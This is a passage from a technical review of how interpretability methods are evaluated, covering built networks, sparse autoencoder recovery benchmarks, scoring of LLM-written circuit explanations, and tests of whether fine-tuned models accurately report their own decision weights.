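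Distributed alignment search did best overall. Mueller and colleagues expected this because it is the only method they tested that uses the proposed algorithm to construct its features, while the others only select from existing features. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, but selecting from these features worked no better than selecting individual neurons.

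For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. On the simpler set of questions, using distributed alignment search to swap the position variable produced the predicted result 77% to 78% of the time, averaged over layers. Swapping the whole layer's activity at one token did so only 44% to 49% of the time.

No method found the carried 1 reliably. Distributed alignment search had an accuracy of about a third on Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues say is no better than chance, and about a half on Llama-3.1. They suggest that these models may have no variable for the carried 1, or may store it in a form the methods cannot detect. A network built to carry the 1 would help separate these possibilities, because a failure to find the variable there would be due to the method.

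One team in the BlackboxNLP task extended distributed alignment search with non-linear functions. On facts about cities, average accuracy in Llama-3.1 rose from 75% to 84% for the continent and from 58% to 70% for the country. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model does not use, as Sutter and colleagues had shown, and call for more controls. The team's simpler method did about as well as its more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring. A direct control would run both methods on networks built to solve a task without the proposed variable.

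### Are built networks a fair test?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and perform one task each, so the results may not carry over to large models. They defend the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that if a method cannot find the circuit in such a simple network, it will not give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model.

Strict training may make built networks harder for some methods to explain, but this argument assumes that they are easier in every relevant way. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the required output. They suggest this could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing, which rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC. EAP often had a very low CMD on ordinary models, where gradients may be more informative. A low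 CMD does not prove that EAP found the right edges, but its low ranking on InterpBench is only weak evidence that it fails on ordinary models.

Success on a built network is also limited evidence that a method will work elsewhere, because built networks do little to test how methods cope with redundancy. Strict training penalises any contribution from outside the circuit, and its later version also discourages spare copies, but ordinary networks have no such constraints. In the built network for name completion, swapping a typical component of the circuit changed the output 99% of the time, compared with an average of 2.8% for the published circuit in GPT-2-small. Part of this gap is because GPT-2-small has many more components, but Gupta and colleagues also suspect that its computation is more spread out or redundant.

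## Scoring the features found by sparse autoencoders

Circuits can be hard to interpret because one neuron often takes part in several concepts. A common explanation for this overlap is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a direction in its activity, and the directions overlap. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover these directions. An SAE with learned features *d₁*, *d₂* and so on describes the activity *x* on an input as

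*x* ≈ *z₁d₁* + *z₂d₂* + … + *c*

The vector *c* is constant, and the strengths *z* are zero for most features and positive for the rest. An encoder, usually one linear step followed by a threshold, computes the strengths from *x*. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active features small. The explanation is that the model's activity on this input consists of the few active features.

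Researchers usually report the quality of the reconstruction *x̂* as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − average ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / average ‖*x* − mean of *x*‖²

Different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activity, so a high reconstruction score does not show that the features are the ones the model uses. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the solution is not unique without further conditions, such as a limit on how similar any two directions can be. Test results also give reason for doubt, since SAE features did no better than individual neurons at locating variables in MIB.

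### Simulating activity with known features

Researchers can test recovery by simulating activity from features they choose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do this as follows:

1. Draw a random direction *fᵢ* of length 1 for each true feature.
2. Decide which features fire. Each has its own probability, and some tend to fire together.
3. Draw a strength *aᵢ* for each feature that fires.
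4. Apply a hierarchy. "Golden retriever" can fire only if "dog" does, and "dog" and "bird" cannot fire together.
5. Add up the results: *x* = Σ *aᵢfᵢ* + a constant.
6. Train the SAE on many such sums, without showing it the directions or the strengths.

The simplest recovery score takes each true feature and finds the learned feature closest to it in direction:

nearest match(*fᵢ*) = max over *j* of cos(*fᵢ*, *dⱼ*)

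Several true features can share the same nearest match, so a stricter score pairs each true feature with a different learned one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total. With *N* true and *L* learned features, the mean after matching is

MCC = (1 / min(*L*, *N*)) × Σ over pairs |cos(*fᵢ*, *dⱼ*)|

These scores concern direction only. To test whether a learned feature fires on the right inputs, researchers treat it as a detector for its matching true feature. Precision is the share of its firings on which the true feature is present, recall is the share of the true feature's appearances on which it fires, and

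F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Suppose a model represents three properties of a text, "French", "food" and "question", as three directions at right angles. Every text in the sample has exactly two of these properties, each with a strength of about 1 (standard deviation 0.1). An SAE could learn one feature for each pair: "French and food", "French and question", and "food and question".

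| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance explained | 98.5% |
| Nearest match, for every true feature | 0.71 |
| Mean after one-to-one matching | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.67 |

The reconstruction is almost perfect, but none of the three features is right. "French and food" fires only on French texts, so its precision as a detector of French is 1, but it misses French questions, so its recall is one half. The wrong features are sparser than the true ones, because each text activates one of them instead of two, so a training objective that rewards sparsity would favor them.

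If the SAE had learned "French and food" once and "question" twice, the average nearest match would be 0.80, because "French" and "food" would both match the same learned feature. One-to-one matching would lower the average to 0.57.

The trick with pairs depends on features firing together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution if the SAE has enough features, the true directions do not overlap positively, and the true features are so sparse that two almost never fire at once.

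An SAE can also go wrong by using too many features at a time. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well. On average, fewer than two of the 32 fired on each input. Bal then trained SAEs that kept a fixed number of features per input, and counted a true feature as recovered if its match had a similarity of at least 0.90:

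| Features kept | Reconstruction error | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

Someone who chose the SAE with the lowest error would have chosen the one with the worst recovery.

Bal's network also shows why direction and firing need separate scores. It stored some pairs of features as opposite directions on one line. A score that ignores the sign, as MCC does, can then match one learned feature almost perfectly to both true features in a pair. But a learned feature's strength cannot be negative, so it fires for one of them and never for the other. Even in a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features never fired when the true feature was present, and in a poorly trained one, 17 of the 22 never fired.

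### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

The larger simulations compare these designs:

| Design | How it limits the active features |
|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input |
| BatchTopK | Fixes the average number over a batch of inputs |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature |
| Matryoshka | Works like BatchTopK, but also has to reconstruct the activity from its first few features alone |
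| Matching Pursuit | Picks the best-fitting feature, subtracts it, and repeats with what remains |

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 firing at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match above 0.8 in BatchTopK. TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

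In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues call this strong reconstruction, which is generous given that their SAEs explained 80% to 89% of the variance in real language models. A careful user might have rejected the SAEs in the simulation on reconstruction alone. Bal's result is better evidence that an SAE can have low reconstruction error and still recover features poorly, although it comes from a much smaller system.

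### Hierarchy, correlation and interference

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features fire at a time. Two thirds of the 16,384 features belong to hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 features because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, but their F1 peaked at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activity contained the information, but the SAEs failed to isolate it.

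Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, which makes their directions overlap more. The other designs then explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its MCC and F1 fell. It apparently used accidental overlaps between the true directions to fit what its first choices had left unexplained.

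Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input and recovered nearly all features in 16 simulated settings. This suggests that flexible encoders do not always overfit as easily as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest. The 16 settings had no hierarchy or correlation, which may explain the difference.

The ranking of designs also changes between simulations. TopK did best for Korznikov and colleagues, but in the simulations by Choi and colleagues its average matched similarity fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. Matryoshka came first in SynthSAEBench, but last of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues ran on the same benchmark with their own settings. These studies are better evidence that recovery can fail than that any one design is best.

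### Which common scores track the truth

For real models, researchers use proxy scores that need no list of true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests three of these scores on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few learned features. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the features most important for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) switches off the features linked to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

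The table gives rank correlations between each proxy and the true quality of the SAEs, for tasks about features that the SAEs should have learned:

| Proxy | Features used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

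Sparse probing tracks the directions fairly well, but with 16 features it no longer distinguishes good SAEs from mediocre ones. Nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions and exact strengths of 4,096 features. SCR with 10 features, its usual setting, scored it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Without the perfect SAE for comparison, SCR looked acceptable at this setting. On real activity from the language model Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 features both got worse as training went on. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

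Two other popular scores, automated interpretability and RAVEL, cannot be tested this way because simulated features have no meaning in words. Automated interpretability has a language model describe a feature, then checks whether the description predicts when the feature fires. RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

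### Random baselines on real models

Korznikov and colleagues tested several proxies on real models by comparing ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. This resembles the dead-salmon study, except that the language model is fully trained and only the SAE is random. They froze either the directions or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, "nearly frozen", each direction could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

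| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The nearly frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these measures do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

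That conclusion holds, but their summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. It uses the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The nearly frozen directions may also have learned real features, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature.

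The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that every SAE scored about 0.5 on RAVEL on the other two layers, which leaves only one informative layer. It also cites a different causal test, based on the name-completion task, in which SAEs with frozen directions did much worse than trained ones.

An experiment by Chanin helps explain why random directions can score well. Chanin shuffled the directions of a real SAE's features, so the features fired as before but had the wrong directions. The sparse probing score stayed at 0.86 and the interpretability score at 0.79, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The first two scores depend only on when features fire, so they provide no evidence about the directions.

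### Is a model's activity a sparse sum?

All these simulations assume that activity is a sparse sum of directions. That assumption is also part of any SAE explanation of a real model, so success on the simulations would not show that it holds there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same worst-case argument about failures that Gupta and colleagues made for InterpBench.

As with InterpBench, that argument holds only if the simulation is no harder than reality in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues say that more realism would only add difficulty, but their simulation packs its features very tightly into 100 dimensions. In SynthSAEBench, a feature's similarity to its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need a billion features to reach that level. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average is about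 0.37. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which setting best resembles a real model.

Some real features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues describe work in which language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, though a circle could also result from compressing several correlated directions. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) scores groups of learned features against 128 simulated multidimensional factors. It reports recovery of 92% to 98% for most methods, but cautions that this does not establish recovery on natural images.

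Choi and colleagues suggest checking whether SAEs trained separately on the same model agree, which requires no simulation. In their simulations, agreement between runs correlated strongly with true recovery (0.90 for directions). Chanin cites a study in which separately trained SAEs shared only about 30% of their features, which suggests poor recovery. High agreement would be weaker evidence of good recovery, because every run on the three-property example could learn the same wrong pairs.

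Board games allow SAEs to be tested on a trained network against a known answer. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a network trained on chess moves, which has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves. The best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1 for having individual features that identify properties of the board. SAEs trained on a random network scored 0.11, and linear classifiers trained with the correct labels scored 0.98. The properties were therefore readable along single directions, as SAEs require, but the SAEs still missed many of them. This does not show that the rest of the network's activity is a sparse sum, and the score does not count features outside the researchers' list of board properties, even if the network uses them.

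## Scoring explanations written in words

Most people need a description in words to understand a circuit or a sparse autoencoder feature, and language models now write many of these descriptions. Scoring a description is harder than scoring a list of edges, because the scorer has to compare its meaning with a reference text and decide how much detail a correct answer needs. For example, suppose a component responds only to words about road transport. The description "it responds to transport" covers every word that activates the component, but it also covers "helicopter", which doesn't activate it.

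### Testing a description by its predictions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark built from more than 2,000 functions with known definitions. Some act on numbers or strings of letters. Others test whether a word relates to a concept, or look up a fact, such as a country's capital, sometimes with an exception for one region. A language model without access to the definition chooses inputs, receives the outputs and writes a description of the function.

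Schwettmann and colleagues tried having GPT-4 compare descriptions directly, but it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same. They therefore used a language model as a judge. It reads a description and three examples of inputs with their outputs, one from the function being described and two from other functions, and picks the example that fits the description. Each function gets ten such tests, and guessing would pass a third of them. The judge's scores for GPT-4's descriptions correlated closely with people's (0.90 for concepts and 0.89 for facts).

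This test can still give high scores to descriptions that miss details. When a function has an exception, only two of its ten test cases involve the exception, so a description that omits it can pass the other eight. GPT-4 almost always missed the exceptions, yet descriptions of functions with exceptions scored slightly higher than descriptions of those without. On string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 82%, but the code it wrote to reproduce the same functions was right only 23% of the time.

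Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Many failures occurred because GPT-4 chose its inputs poorly. It tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which give no information about a function that responds to spiders. Giving it ten words to start from, two of them relevant, raised its score on concepts from 56% to 89%.

### Reference texts traced from a program

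FIND tests descriptions of what a function does, but not descriptions of the parts inside a network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests descriptions of parts with AgenticInterpBench. It uses 84 InterpBench networks, which Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known programs. An agent, meaning a language model that can run experiments, receives the circuit and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and has to describe each component and the overall task. The circuits contain 163 components in total, an average of only about two each.

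Khan and colleagues wrote the reference texts by tracing each component back to a variable in the source program. In the frac_prevs network, which computes the running fraction of *x* tokens, InterpBench's records link the variable "is_x" to the first MLP block, so the researchers described this block as computing whether each token is *x*. They described the attention head as aggregating the fraction over previous positions.

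Each component also has one of five labels:

| Label | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Detects a property of one token | 15 |
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example by counting | 32 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | 11 |

An agent gets three main scores. Label accuracy is the share of components with exactly the right label. For description quality, judges give each description 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right), and Khan and colleagues rescale the average to 0–1. For task accuracy, judges mark the description of the whole task right or wrong. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge every text separately, and only the lower mark counts. Khan and colleagues chose this rule because they consider it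 more harmful to credit a false claim than to deny credit to an incomplete one. The rule also limits the effect of a judge favouring its own writing.

One of their examples shows how much a score can depend on detail. An agent wrote that the head in frac_prevs computes the running fraction by attending mostly to positions with an *x*. This explanation received a score of 1 because the correct head attends equally to all previous positions. The program does work that way, but InterpBench's training constrains a head's output and not its attention, so a trained head that favoured *x* could still produce an output that depends only on the fraction. Scoring this detail fairly would require checking the trained head's attention as well as the program.

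### Do the judges agree with people?

Researchers usually measure agreement between markers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance can lower measured agreement considerably. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people gave the same yes-or-no label to 81% of examples, but their kappa was only 0.49, which implies that they would have agreed on about 62% by chance. Kappa between people and the LLM judge was slightly higher, at 0.60, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

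Khan and colleagues had two people mark 68 component descriptions and 40 task descriptions without knowing which model wrote them. The table gives kappa for the two people, and for the lower human mark against the lower LLM mark:

| | Person and person | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Component descriptions | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Task descriptions | 0.96 | 0.80 |

This check matters more than using two judges, because taking the lower mark does not help when both judges make the same mistake. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 LLM judges with people on texts in Indian languages. On subjective questions, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of that level. Most of this gap disappeared on the one question with a verifiable answer. That is encouraging for benchmarks with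 known programs, where most of what a judge has to decide can be checked against the reference.

Agreement between judges also depends on the form of the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), two LLM judges used explanations to predict how a model would answer altered questions. The judges made the same prediction 53% of the time when the explanation was the model's written reasoning, but 14% of the time when it was feature attributions that a language model had rewritten as prose. One judge was much more likely than the other to decide that the rewritten explanations supported no answer.

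### Observing, guessing and testing

Khan and colleagues also built an agent, HyVE, that examines one component at a time:

1. **Observe.** The agent plans what to measure, writes and runs the code, and summarises the results.
2. **Guess.** It proposes a role for the component.
3. **Test.** It plans an intervention, such as switching the component off or swapping its activity between inputs, and runs it. If the result counts against the guess, the agent returns to step 2, for up to three guesses per component.
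4. **Label and summarise.** After examining every component, it sees the five labels for the first time, assigns them, and describes the whole task.

In frac_prevs, the agent found that the first MLP block's output for *x* was far from its outputs for other letters, which were nearly identical. It guessed that the block detects *x*. Swapping the block's output for *x* with its output for another letter changed the network's answer almost exactly as changing the letter itself would.

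Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task accuracy | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Share of code runs without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because all the aggregators and routers are attention heads and all the other components are MLP blocks. Someone who called every head an aggregator and every block a mapper would score 0.64 without examining any network. The description scores are more informative, and even the best models earned only about 60% of the marks.

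The agents' failures came more often from testing their guesses than from the guesses themselves. In a sample of 17 components, the guesses of the three stronger models almost always followed from what they had observed, while Qwen often added details it had no evidence for. Human raters judged GPT-5.4's test plans the best, but nearly half of its code runs failed, often because of wrong array sizes or miscounted positions. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often checked only part of the guess. The raters did not agree well on the quality of the plans (kappa 0.37), so the ranking of plans is uncertain.

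The scores give agents little reason to test their guesses. When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's testing step, Claude's description quality fell only from 0.58 to 0.51 and GPT-5.4's from 0.46 to 0.45. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same Claude model but no prescribed steps. It matched HyVE's task accuracy of 77% but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

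### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, which can add three numbers, *A* + *B* + *C*. Nobody wrote a program for the circuit that does this, so they established the role of each of its ten components through their own interventions. Switching off one head that carries *A* to the end of the prompt reduced accuracy from 100% to 19%. Other heads are backups. Switching off one of the heads that carry *C* barely changed accuracy by itself, but switching it off when the main head for *C* was already off reduced accuracy from 75% to 41%. They also included four late components whose outputs point towards the answer but that the model hardly needs.

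| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude corrected its explanation of another backup head through testing. It first guessed that the head was a main carrier of *C*, but switching the head off did not reduce accuracy. Claude then guessed that the head was a backup, and confirmed this by switching it off together with the two stronger heads.

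Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark but the worst on this circuit, often because it mistook components whose output resembled the answer for its causes. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is a reason not to rely on the benchmark alone, since its networks contain few backup components or misleading ones of this kind.

### When experts supply the reference

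For ordinary models, the obvious reference is what human researchers have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on six published circuits. The paper's agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.1, describes each component and groups components with similar roles. A judge, GPT-5, matches each description to one of the roles the experts reported. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, although it rarely matched them completely. It did no better overall than a single prompt containing the results of a fixed set of experiments.

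Matching against a short list of roles can be easy. In a circuit that completes a sentence with a year later than the one given, the experts named only two roles. All eight attention heads have one role and all four MLP blocks have the other, so a component's type is enough to find its match.

The experts' accounts can also be incomplete. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this accurately could be scored lower for disagreeing with the published label.

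The published answer may also be in a language model's training data. When asked about the name-completion circuit in GPT-2-small without access to experiments, Claude listed many of the circuit's heads and their roles, and GPT-5 recalled parts of it. During the analysis, however, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper. For another circuit, which tracks objects in boxes, Claude said it did not know the study but guessed an algorithm broadly similar to the published one.

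Haklay and colleagues mixed the Claude agent's experimental results with shuffled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. Accuracy on name completion fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's accuracy. With fewer shuffled results, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent remembered the answer or because it could still see the pattern. Khan and colleagues largely avoid the problem of memory by using obscure programs and leaving out name completion.

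Comparing final answers also leaves out how an agent reached them. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes examining the research itself, using an agent that runs a study's code and reads its write-up. In 30 pieces of interpretability research, this agent found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

### Swapping components with the same role

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert account. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They make two exchanges for each pair of heads, one of the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and one of the weights that determine what it passes on (OV). The distance between the heads is the average change in the model's predictions:

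distance = ½ × (change after swapping KQ + change after swapping OV)

They then check whether the agent's groups contain heads that are close together. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means that the head fits its group well, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group. The averages were:

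| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2-small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Name completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The experts' groups always score higher than random ones, which suggests that the test measures something real, but most of their scores are low. Heads in different layers may do the same job but read their inputs in different forms, in which case exchanging their weights would still disrupt the model.

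The test scores only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads perfectly, describe every group wrongly and still get the best possible score. The test also does not cover MLP blocks, and two heads that barely affect the output might look alike only because exchanging them changes almost nothing. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

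### Computing the right answer

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Gross and Spieker (2026) test explanations with a program called a model checker instead of experts or LLM judges. Language models write these explanations to say why a policy chose its actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a trained network that steers an agent through a grid. The explanations rely on claims about the environment, for instance that an action is dangerous. The model checker can calculate whether these claims are true if researchers know every possible state and the probability of each move between states.

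Let *V*(*s*) be the best achievable probability of reaching the goal from state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) the probability after taking action *a* and acting optimally from then on. Then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s′* given *s* and *a*) × *V*(*s′*)

and *V*(*s*) is the largest *Q* among the available actions. Suppose moving right reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a hole, while moving up always leads to a square with *V* = 0.9. Then *Q* is 0.8 for right and 0.9 for up, so the claim that right is the best move is false.

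Gross and Spieker used the model checker Storm to grade answers to questions about seven environments, including a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle and a dam. They asked for the best or worst action, a ranking of all actions, which of two states is safer, and whether a state is a dead end or one that every successful route must pass through. For each question type, they chose up to 20 cases they expected to be difficult.

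| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

The hardest questions were whether a set of states contained a dead end and which action was worst. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing and 0.98 on a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, but only 0.59 on scheduling jobs, where random answers scored 0.53. Both puzzles are famous, so memory may have helped, although they are also simpler because they involve no chance. Gross and Spieker's marking of estimated probabilities is unclear. They say an estimate counts as correct only if it equals the exact value, yet random answers to this question scored between 0.45 and 0.75.

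The marking is automatic because the models give structured answers, such as a ranked list of actions, instead of prose. The questions are about the best behaviour in the environment, not why a particular policy chose an action. If a badly trained policy moves right in the example above, the reason might be that it overestimates the value of that move, and a model could know that up is better without knowing this. Gross and Spieker therefore treat passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanations. They add that the same method could check claims about what a fixed policy's actions lead to, though this would not show why its network chose them.

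## Scoring what models report about their own decisions

Researchers can ask a language model why it made a decision. To score its answer, they can first train the model to follow a particular decision rule and then ask it what the rule is.

### Training in a decision rule

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this in four steps:

1. **Choose the weights.** They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute has a random weight from −100 to 100. An option's score is the sum of its attributes, each put on a common scale and multiplied by its weight, and Macbeth prefers the higher score.
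2. **Train the model to choose.** They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means training the finished models further, on 50 choices by each character. The examples never mentioned the weights.
3. **Estimate the weights in use.** Each model made 50 new choices per character. A logistic regression then found the weights that best predicted those choices.
4. **Ask for the weights.** In separate conversations, the model saw two options and had to state how heavily it weighted each attribute, without giving its choice. The researchers averaged ten such reports.

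If *dᵢ* is the difference between options A and B on attribute *i*, as a share of that attribute's range, the regression assumes

Prob(model picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ *uᵢdᵢ*))

and finds the used weights *u*. With *w* for the chosen weights and *r* for the reported ones, the two scores are

- learning = correlation of *w* and *u*
- faithfulness = correlation of *u* and *r*

To see why faithfulness uses *u* and not *w*, suppose the model learned Macbeth's tastes imperfectly:

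| | Size | Ceiling height | Natural light | Walkability | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen weights | −80 | −40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Used weights | −20 | −40 | 60 | 20 | −20 |

Condo A is larger than condo B by half the range and has more light by a quarter of the range. By the chosen weights, A scores 25 points lower than B, so Macbeth should pick B. By the used weights, A scores 5 points higher, so the model leans towards A. The learning score is 0.69. If we marked reports against the chosen weights, a report that repeated the used weights would score only 0.69, even though it would describe the model's decisions perfectly. A report that repeated the chosen weights would score 1, although the model does not follow them.

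Plunkett and colleagues obtained these correlations:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Faithfulness | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Used weights and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Faithfulness after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models, which had not learned the characters' tastes, gave answers almost unrelated to the used weights, so common sense cannot explain the fine-tuned models' reports. Still, with a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the used weights. Some of the shortfall may come from measurement error, because the used weights are estimates too.

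For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correct answers in this training were the chosen weights rather than the used ones. Where the two differed, the model had probably kept some common-sense preferences, and they did not want the training to succeed only by teaching models to report those preferences.

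For 100 new characters whose tastes the models had to imagine, the same training raised faithfulness from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that only got better at expressing common tastes as numbers would also improve.

### Learning to decide before learning to report

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of five sizes, training only small sets of added weights, called adapters. Models of every size learned to choose well, with learning scores of about 0.9, but faithfulness recovered during training only in the largest, which has 32 billion weights. Faithfulness ended up negative in two models of intermediate size, and the reason remains unknown.

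The researchers then tuned the training of the largest model and compared two checkpoints, copies saved during training:

| Checkpoint | Learning | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. Its choices were already good at the first checkpoint and improved only a little, while its reports went from poor to accurate. Researchers who tested only one of these checkpoints could have concluded that the model can report its preferences accurately or that it cannot, depending on which one they tested.

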